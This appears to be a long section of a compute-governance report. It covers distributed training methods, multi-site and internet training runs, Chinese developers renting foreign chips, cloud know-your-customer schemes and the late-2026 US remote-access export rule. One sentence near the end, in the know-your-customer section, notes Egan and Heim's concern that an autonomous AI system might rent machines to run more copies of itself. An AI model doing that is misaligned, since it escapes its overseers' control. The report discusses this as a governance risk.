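The simplest way to divide training among sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and calculates gradients from a different share of the batch. The sites then average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy, so the copies stay identical from one batch to the next.

If the sites skipped the exchange, each copy would learn only from its own data and the copies would drift apart. Averaging them later does not always fix this. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares training to walking downhill in a landscape where height is the model's error. Two copies may descend parallel valleys, and their average may be on the hill between the valleys, where the error is higher.

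The gradients are as large as the model itself. Inside a data centre, the links are fast enough to carry them after every batch. A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits a second (Mbps). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what that would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, if each site sent and received 32 bits per parameter:

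time per update = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 updates, so training it this way would take about 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, a model could have at most about 600 million parameters.

Unreliable machines are a second obstacle, because every copy of the model has to wait for the slowest one. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that even in Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s, failures interrupted the training of Llama 3.1 405B 419 times in 54 days. Meta could restart from a saved checkpoint each time, but a network of volunteers, whose machines may leave every few minutes, would make little progress between restarts.

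### Low-communication training and its cost

In low-communication training, each site works alone for many batches before it exchanges anything. Most current methods descend from DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. At the start of a round, all M sites hold the same model, θ. Each site trains its copy for H batches and ends with its own version, θ_m. The sites then average the differences between the starting model and the new versions:

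Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

They update the shared model with this average, usually carrying over part of the previous round's update, and start the next round from the result. Exchanging once every H batches cuts total traffic by a factor of H. With 500 batches per round, DeepSeek-V3 would need about 470 exchanges instead of 235,000, but at eight days each, these would still take more than ten years.

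Compression reduces the traffic further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each took 14 bits, 2 for the value and 12 for its position, which cut the data by a factor of 146 compared with sending every number at 32 bits. Each site stored what it left out and added it to a later exchange. If the same compression worked for DeepSeek-V3, all 470 exchanges would take less than a month. Epoch AI cautions that many of these methods are untested at large scale or in combination.

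The loss in quality from training copies of a model separately grows with the number of copies. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models with an exchange every 30 batches and compared their error at predicting text with that of ordinary data-parallel training on the same amount of data.

| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
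|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million parameters | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion parameters | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow. With two copies, the largest model in the table did slightly better than under ordinary training, and further runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters confirmed this. But removing even a 1% increase in error takes much more compute. Epoch AI estimates from these results that using eight copies instead of one is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. Extending the trend to 10,000 copies gives a sixfold loss, though Epoch AI calls this calculation naive, and nobody has measured the effect near that scale. Newer methods may do better. In the tests described in *SPICE* (2026), each copy sent fewer numbers to more partners, which limited the loss of quality as the number of copies grew.

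### Large companies with several data centres

Companies split training runs among data centres mainly because they struggle to get enough electricity in one place. According to Kryś and colleagues, Google trained Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centres, but the distances between the sites are not public. Google also trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to link its AI data centres in different regions into one training network. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis said that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its sites.

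Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10 GW network of data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare. Optical fibre totalling 4,800 km would connect the sites. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, the network could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times as much as Grok 4's training run.

The design uses ordinary data parallelism, so the sites exchange gradients after every batch. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters and about 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds per batch. Each exchange has to finish in about a quarter of a second if the run is to take no more than 5% longer. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre. Sending the gradients in the remaining time requires 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic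 cable MAREA.

Epoch AI puts the fibre and switches for that capacity at $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres. The servers would cost another $150 billion. These are engineering estimates, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the particular power plants it chose would probably not all be available.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can get the power. Each additional site needs its own permits and staff, the links between sites add points of failure, and a future training method might need faster communication than long-distance links can provide. Limits on power favor multiple sites, because many power companies are reluctant to commit several gigawatts to one customer, and in the United States, requests to connect more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process. Epoch AI expected single sites to grow to about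 a gigawatt, which Colossus 2 has already passed, and companies to mostly use linked sites above 10 gigawatts.

A monitor would have little trouble finding sites like these. Even the smallest in Epoch AI's design is 30 times the 10 MW size at which satellite searches begin to fail. Adding up the computation across sites is harder. European and Californian thresholds count a run's operations wherever they take place, but a monitor who measures one site gets only part of the total. The rescinded American order counted only clusters within a single data centre, so two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would both have fallen below its reporting limit, although together they exceeded it.

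To add up the computing power of several sites, a monitor has to know that they are working on the same run. Ownership is the best clue. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough compute for frontier models, even counting all their sites, and that a government could easily track those companies' chip purchases. They also argued that linking many small sites with fibre would require large construction projects, which would be easy to track.

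The argument about fibre is weaker than the one about ownership. Kryś and colleagues note that the United States already has vast amounts of "dark fibre", unused cables already in the ground, so a company may not need to dig. Low-communication methods also need much less capacity. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. A trillion-parameter model that exchanged updates as often would need a few hundred gigabits a second. By Epoch AI's figures, that would fit within one of the 64 channels on a single pair of fibres.

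Google DeepMind's method also lets each site train at its own pace. A central program combines the updates from sites that have reported, without waiting for the rest. The method is designed to keep a run going when chips fail. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a simulation with 2.4 million chips, in which a single synchronised run did useful work with 40% of its capacity, compared with 86% for a run divided into 16 independent groups. The real experiments used roughly a thousand chips. Models trained with this method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training.

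Because of this flexibility, closing one site would slow such a run without stopping it. The flexibility may also make power readings less useful for linking sites. In Epoch AI's design, all 23 sites would finish each batch at the same time, so their power draw should rise and fall together every few seconds. Sites that train at their own pace would not share that rhythm. No published experiment has tested whether a monitor could link sites by their power draw in either case.

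### Pooling small clusters over the internet

Several start-ups have trained models over the internet, partly to give people outside the largest companies a share in AI development. The table shows the main runs with published details. The compute figures for Consilience 40B and Pluralis-8B are estimates from the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Who took part |
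|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved clusters of eight H100s |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with at least eight B200 chips, 17 at a time on average |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

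In the Covenant-72B run, each participant trained alone for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so its chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. The figure for the earlier INTELLECT-1 run was about 82%, although its model was about a seventh the size. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on almost twice as much text. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison imperfect.

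The reported connection speeds don't fit the rest of these figures. A compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, and a participant must download up to 19 of them in each round. At the stated limit of 500 megabits a second, downloading 19 updates would take about ten minutes instead of 70 seconds. A limit of 500 megabytes a second would roughly fit, but few homes have such a connection. Covenant-72B is therefore better evidence that small data centres can train together than that households can.

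It was also a small project. By the speeds Rahman lists for this generation of chips, eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, so the network had roughly 310 H100-equivalents on average and drew about 0.3 MW. Even if one company had put all the chips in one building, the site would have been far too small for satellites to find, so spreading them out made little difference to how visible the run was to satellites.

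Pluralis-8B tested the idea on weaker equipment. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven consecutive parts, and each contributor's machine held only one. Batches passed from machine to machine, with the data compressed about a hundredfold between parts. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run, and the network achieved 63% of the efficiency of a cluster of H100s. Its reported speed and efficiency imply a pooled capacity of only about 41 H100-equivalents. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need nearly a thousand times that capacity.

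0G Labs (2026), a company that builds decentralised computing services, may have completed a larger run. It says that in July 2025 it trained a model with 107 billion parameters over ordinary connections of 1 gigabit a second. Its announcement gives neither the amount of training data nor any test results, so outsiders cannot compare the run with the others. In March 2026, the company said it had begun retraining the model publicly.

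Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet than pretraining, because the machines that generate a model's attempts at tasks can use a version that is several updates old and don't have to wait for one another. To train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts, and these used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. INTELLECT-2 seems to perform worse than the model it started from, but Kryś and colleagues say it is unclear whether the decentralised training was responsible.

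### How fast the networks are growing

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The compute used in the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs had recently been growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

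The runs published since then suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B was still the largest run of its kind that Rahman knew of in May 2026. It used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect had published about 15 months earlier. That is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier, although two runs are weak evidence of a trend. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, which is now 17 months old. If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the largest now use closer to 10,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

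Epoch AI also found that the largest data centres had about 300 times the computing power of the network that trained Covenant-72B. It used a figure of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the network, but the batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s of actual training. With that figure, the ratio would be about 4,000.

Internet training runs are much closer to the legal thresholds. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the largest internet run grows fivefold a year, it would pass that threshold about two years after Covenant-72B, or after one year if it grows 20-fold a year.

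### The dispute over internet training

Researchers used to think slow connections would rule out training frontier models over the internet. In 2025, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that training a frontier model across ordinary computers was almost impossible. By December of that year, Epoch AI had concluded that it was probably feasible, although the models would be somewhat worse. Epoch AI now doubts that these networks of computers can gather enough chips.

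Epoch AI compared decentralised training with two existing networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a 100-day run would reach about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's, if every operation contributed to training. At 30% utilisation, it would reach only 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The other network, Bitcoin, has machines and buildings worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's machines cannot train models, so the comparison shows only how much investment a decentralised network can attract.

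Epoch AI concluded from these comparisons that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but were unlikely to reach frontier scale this decade. It does not expect the leading companies to adopt internet training, because they can afford more efficient data centres.

Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, but they worry that such networks could create problems for governments long before they reach the frontier. More groups would be able to develop capable models. A developer could divide a run into smaller jobs at several cloud companies, none of which would know the size of the whole run. And if a network had no central operator, a government that wanted to stop a dangerous model would have no one it could order to shut it down.

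Current networks still have central parts. Pluralis runs the service that admits machines to its network, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an internet services company. According to Kryś and colleagues, nobody had yet built a fully decentralised training network in 2025, though some developers were trying to. They also see benefits, since owners of private data could help train a model without handing the data over, and models owned by many people could limit the power of the largest companies. A rule that stopped all training over the internet would prevent these uses too.

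Epoch AI's forecast covers public networks that have to attract volunteers and investors, so it does not establish what a government or a rich company could do by buying chips and deliberately spreading them across sites. Rahman's simulation, published in May 2026, suggests that training runs above current legal thresholds are feasible on clusters too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, though at a considerably higher cost than in one data centre. Its central assumptions come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so its results for much larger networks are uncertain, especially above 10^26 FLOP.

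### What monitors could do about it

Rahman rated six possible responses by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by how much they would burden everyone else. He recommends the first four. The ratings are his judgement and do not come from tests.

| Response | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
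| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

Spreading a training run over many sites makes a registry more useful, because the run becomes less efficient and needs more chips. If it needed six times as many, as in Epoch AI's rough estimate for 10,000 copies, 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 234,000 H100-equivalents instead of 39,000. That is about a quarter of the million that Koopmanschap and Barten expected to remain unaccounted for worldwide, so a registry would need much better coverage than today's ownership estimates to rule out such a run.

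Older chips are again the main gap, and methods that let different generations of chips train together keep the older ones useful for longer. Rahman also discusses a feature for future chips that would allow fast communication only within an approved group. He expects it to block distributed training, but that is doubtful because low-communication methods are designed to avoid the need for fast links.

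The treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman also works, set its registration limit by speed alone, at the equivalent of 16 H100s. But some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, and memory determines how large a model a site can hold. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes adding a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Sites kept below both limits would have to train a smaller model or divide a larger one among themselves, which requires more communication.

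MIRI estimates that the change would force a secret project to use about five times as many sites and would nearly double its costs. Rahman's paper gives a smaller increase, about 50%, for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Both estimates come from the same simulator, so they share its uncertainties.

Registration does not find hidden clusters, but it helps once someone has found one. An inspector may be unable to prove that a small cluster was part of a larger run, but if the cluster is above the limit, failing to register it is already a violation. The burden on honest operators may be heavier than Rahman suggests, though. He notes that a standard server with eight older chips falls below the memory limit. But a server with eight B200s exceeds the limit on speed, so a university that bought just one would have to register it, as would every participant in the Covenant-72B run.

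Whistleblower programmes become more useful as a secret project grows, because each site needs people to install and maintain the equipment. MIRI argues that an operation with tens of thousands of sites could not rely on all of them to keep quiet. A run just above today's legal thresholds would need far fewer sites, so this argument is strongest for the largest projects. State projects are also harder to expose, since employees may have little protection from their own government and a foreign programme may not be able to reach them. Rahman proposes a whistleblower programme covering unauthorised training runs, modelled on the American whistleblower bill for chip exports.

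Monitoring internet traffic is much less promising. Encryption hides the content, and low-communication training sends too little data to stand out reliably. Kryś and colleagues are more hopeful about rented machines, because cloud companies can observe how much data a customer's machines exchange and with which addresses. The companies would have to share this information to recognise a run divided among several of them.

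Inspections are most useful once a monitor has a lead. Rahman cites the American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear sites, which took place 18 times a year when the scheme was fully running. Evidence from one site, such as purchase records or network logs, could lead inspectors to others. They would need to visit several sites at about the same time, because a run that tolerates failures can continue without the first one. Financial investigators could also look for the purchases behind a network, as they already look for criminals who launder money through many small payments. Rahman expects this to work well against private companies in market economies, where buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips is hard to keep out of the accounts.

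## Developers in one place, data centres in another: cloud records and cases

Even a training run at a single site can be hard to attribute, because its developers often work in another state or country and do not own the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco and rent nearly all of their compute. One of OpenAI's main data centres is in Abilene, Texas.

According to Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) in *Governing Through the Cloud*, developers often rent computing power because data centres have a high upfront cost and companies that run many of them can do so more cheaply. The paper's examples include OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. A developer's staff can start and supervise the work over a network connection, so they do not need to be near the machines.

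When a developer and the data centre it uses are in different places within one country, the regulator has few problems, since the same government can demand records from the developer, the cloud company and the owner of the building. If the three are in different countries, no single government has authority over all of them.

### Chinese developers on foreign machines

The best-documented cross-border cases involve Chinese developers. American export rules barred them from buying Nvidia's best chips, but until November 2026 the rules did not clearly stop them from renting them abroad. Most of the evidence comes from journalists who cite unnamed sources, and the companies have confirmed little of it.

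Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, intending to build AI models in data centres there and take the models back to China. Hard drives are a practical way to move a training dataset. The 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B, at four bytes each, would take up about 62 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large drives.

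Larger companies soon did the same. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia by late 2025, according to The Irish Times (*China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, 2025). The data centres were in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia and belonged to foreign companies, so the training technically complied with American rules, according to TechSpot. People in the data centre business told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many AI companies now train their models abroad and run them at home, because inference needs less computing power (财经, *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, August 2026).

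Chips can pass through several companies before a developer uses them. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a server builder in California, and 2,300 of them ended up in 32 racks that an Indonesian company operates. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, uses these chips remotely. Lawyers considered this legal, according to Tom's Hardware. The racks have the computing power of roughly 5,200 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 75 days at 30% utilisation.

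Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) describes a much larger project, in which ByteDance planned to work with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. That is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in seven weeks.

Such arrangements also exist outside Southeast Asia. Tencent reportedly uses Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Tokyo company with data centres in Japan and Australia (Asianet Newsable, *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, 2025). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Business Standard, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, citing Nikkei Asia).

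### Where did Moonshot train Kimi K3?

In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks. Within days, journalists and the White House were trying to find out which machines Moonshot had used to train it.

*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports a social media post by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell line, and of using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

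*The Information* gave a different account. Its sources said Moonshot had combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud companies because neither could supply enough Blackwell chips, and that engineers had improved the network between the separate data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Bloomberg's sources said Moonshot had rented about 20,000 Nvidia H200 chips from Alibaba, one of its investors. Alibaba denied that the chips were H200s but did not deny supplying Nvidia chips. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs* adds that Moonshot also had access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but that Bloomberg could not tell whether the company rented or bought them.

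The three accounts could all be true, since a developer may use one cluster for pretraining, another for experiments and a third to serve customers. But nobody outside the companies has published a record that shows which of them are. K3 was one of the most closely watched models of the year, and the American government could draw on an intelligence service and a cooperative chip maker, so a monitor would probably learn less about a developer that had attracted no attention.

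### What separation costs a monitor

A monitor that finds a data centre still has to identify its customers, and Epoch AI could only guess who used the Bayin Ulanqab site. Sales records can also be misleading about where chips are used. Nvidia books about 22% of its revenue through Singapore, but more than 99% of the chips billed there go to data centres elsewhere, according to the 财经 article.

Starting from the developer is no easier. An inspector at Moonshot's offices in Beijing would find the people who built Kimi K3, but not the chips they used. The useful evidence there would be invoices and login records, which the company could withhold from a foreign government.

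In Tencent's case, American law governs the export of the chips, Japanese law applies to the cloud company, Chinese law applies to the developer, and some of the data centres are in Australia. To find out which machines did which work, an investigator would need help from several of these governments, which do not all want the same outcome.

Code and weights also move far more easily than chips. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer in under 40 minutes. The files needed to resume an unfinished run are several times larger, but they would still transfer in hours. If a government closed the data centre, the developer could continue from its last checkpoint at another site, and a finished model would be unaffected.

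However, the developer would need enough free chips at the new site. If *The Information* is right, Moonshot could not find enough Blackwell chips at any single supplier, so losing one of its two suppliers would have set it back. Closing a site therefore delays a run for as long as the developer needs to find replacement capacity. The delay would be short for a company with spare clusters in several countries and much longer for one that had already rented everything available.

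American export rules no longer cover model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced models. The government never enforced it, and a Commerce Department rule formally removed that control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### What a cloud company can see

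Renting also helps a monitor because it leaves a contract, payment records and usage logs with another company, which knows both the customer and the machines. A developer with its own data centre can keep its records to itself.

Heim and colleagues examined how much a cloud company can learn from information that it already collects, without reading the customer's code or data.

| Question | Can the cloud company answer it? |
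|---|---|
| Who pays for the machines? | Yes, from billing records, if the customer gave its real identity |
| How many chips did the customer use, and for how long? | Yes, from billing records |
| Was the work training or inference? | Probably, from technical data on how the hardware was used |
| What data did the model learn from? | No |
| Did the developer run a particular safety test? | No |

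The second row gives a rough measure of compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 39,000 H100s for 100 days uses about 94 million chip-hours, which no cloud company could miss in its billing records. The bill gives only an upper limit on compute, because the same chips at full utilisation would have performed 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. To narrow the range, the company would need data on chip utilisation.

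The third row was partly a forecast when Heim and colleagues wrote it in 2024. The 2026 experiments with chip sensors support it for ordinary training, though only on small machines. To answer the last two questions, the company would need access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing, in which protected hardware can prove facts about a job without exposing its contents, might eventually provide the answers, but that still needs research.

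"Governing Through the Cloud" proposes that cloud companies protect models against theft, keep records of large-scale use, verify who their customers are and what kind of work they do, and cut off customers who break the rules. Governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them, and banks keep records and report suspicious payments. Cloud companies already have duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

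Heim and colleagues see two main weaknesses. Customers may disguise their work to defeat the classification, and developers may move to countries whose cloud companies have no such duties. They therefore consider international adoption essential. A related difficulty in the Chinese cases is that the company with the usage logs may be several contracts away from the one that sold the chips.

### Know-your-customer checks

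Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which banks have long followed, require a business to verify who its clients are before serving them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending these rules to companies that rent out large amounts of AI compute. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before providing access to advanced chips.

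The scheme would apply only above a threshold, measured in total operations. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could calculate the total without new equipment. The government would review the threshold regularly as training became more efficient. Above the threshold, companies would verify customers, look for fraud, keep records and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government. A unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme with help from industry.

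Egan and Heim argue that renting out computing power gives a government finer control than selling chips. Once a chip has left the country, the seller cannot take it back or choose what it computes. Rented access provides computing power only while it lasts, and the cloud company can limit it or switch it off. They therefore opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services, which would cost American companies customers and push Chinese developers towards machines that the American government could not observe.

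The argument depends on the cloud company answering to the government that wants the information. It fits a Chinese customer of Amazon or Microsoft well, but it fits Tencent's arrangement in Japan only if Tokyo cooperates or Washington can influence the operator through its supply of chips. It also depends on customers giving their real identities. Banks have spent decades looking for the owners behind shell companies, and AI developers can use such companies too. Even before November 2026, a Chinese company that hid its ownership and rented foreign chips through a front risked prosecution in the United States, according to the 财经 article.

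Egan and Heim also considered that an AI system acting on its own might try to rent machines to run more copies of itself. A rule that every large customer must be a verified legal entity would give the cloud company a reason to refuse.

### Runs split between cloud companies

If a reporting threshold applies to each cloud company separately, a run split among several companies can go unreported. Suppose a run needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is 10^26. If three companies each provide 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the total, none of them has to report the run.

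Bank customers who divide a large deposit into small ones to stay under a reporting limit are "structuring" it. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) apply the term to developers who split or modify their computing work to avoid regulation. They listed forms this could take, designed a detection method around what cloud companies can realistically observe, and worked through how adversaries might respond. They concluded that detection is probably feasible and practical. Their evidence is an analysis of scenarios, so it does not give the error rates a regulator would face with real customer records. They also discuss future changes in AI workloads that could defeat their method.

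In the example with three cloud companies, somebody must also add up the parts. Egan and Heim expected that cloud companies would have to work with one another and the government to prevent evasion, and asked the American government for guidance on how competitors could share customer information without breaking antitrust law. It would be simpler for each company to report large customers to one government office, using a common identifier for the customer and its parent company. The reporting threshold for each company would have to be well below the legal limit for the whole run, so the office would also receive reports about many customers who had broken no rule.

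If the reports about Kimi K3 are correct, Moonshot split its training between suppliers because chips were scarce, so a split run is not by itself evidence of bad intent. Cloud companies might still detect a split run from the traffic between sites, but the companies in this case were Chinese, and an American regulator would have had no right to their logs.

### The law in late 2026

The American government first tried a general reporting requirement. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump rescinded the order a year later.

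Export law did not fill the gap. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access, issue licences and impose penalties. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still before the Senate in mid-November and will lapse if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

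BIS went ahead without the act, and its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will supply a "significant" volume of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

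The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". For a given chip, this is the peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number:

H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. A cluster of this size draws less than 1 MW and would perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at 30% utilisation, which is below the European threshold for systemic risk. It is far too small for satellites to find reliably, so the rule depends on records. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) considers the limit low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

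Several provisions deal with problems from the earlier cases. The rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centres", which share work over a network, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. It also covers access through an intermediary. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point, and those already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. The rule also applies when somebody else rents the machines to train a model for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

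The rule includes a form of know-your-customer (KYC) check, under which chip exporters have to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese persons directly or indirectly own them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that if the data centre will not or cannot answer, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping. This gives Washington influence over operators abroad that need Nvidia's next shipment, but less over those that already have all the chips they want.

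The rule may be hard to enforce for two reasons. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, but companies train these on the same chips as language models. An operator would have to trust the customer's stated purpose or find a way to check it. The rule's legal basis is also open to question. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress, and WilmerHale points out that the bureau now claims much of that authority without the act.

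Before the rule appeared, Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. Moonshot talked to at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly for inference, and also asked about training. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Nvidia had told data centres to give Chinese customers no more than 49% of their capacity. That cap would allow 49,000 chips at a site with 100,000 H100s, about 65 times the new threshold. After the rule took effect, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

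The rule's reporting requirement depends on who owns the customer, so an American or European developer could rent 100,000 chips without triggering a report, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme could cover any customer above its threshold. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). A company that reported a large customer could lose that customer to a competitor that did not report.

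Other governments have done less. The frontier AI laws of the European Union, California and New York impose duties on developers, not on the companies that rent out the machines. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to verify their customers, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures would help show how much compute the country holds, but not who is using it.

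### Cloud companies that develop AI

Cloud records are most useful when the cloud company has no stake in the customer's work. But many of the largest owners of AI chips also develop models. Google, which had about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, trains its Gemini models on its own chips. Meta and SpaceXAI also own large clusters and build their own models, as do Alibaba and ByteDance in China. When such a company trains a model on its own machines, no outside party issues a bill or keeps a log.

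Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a company could not escape them by not listing itself as a customer. Egan and Heim also thought that technology companies might keep KYC-style records of their own large projects, but left the details to later research. Such records would show a regulator what to check, but they would still be self-reports, with the same weakness as developers' own estimates of training compute.

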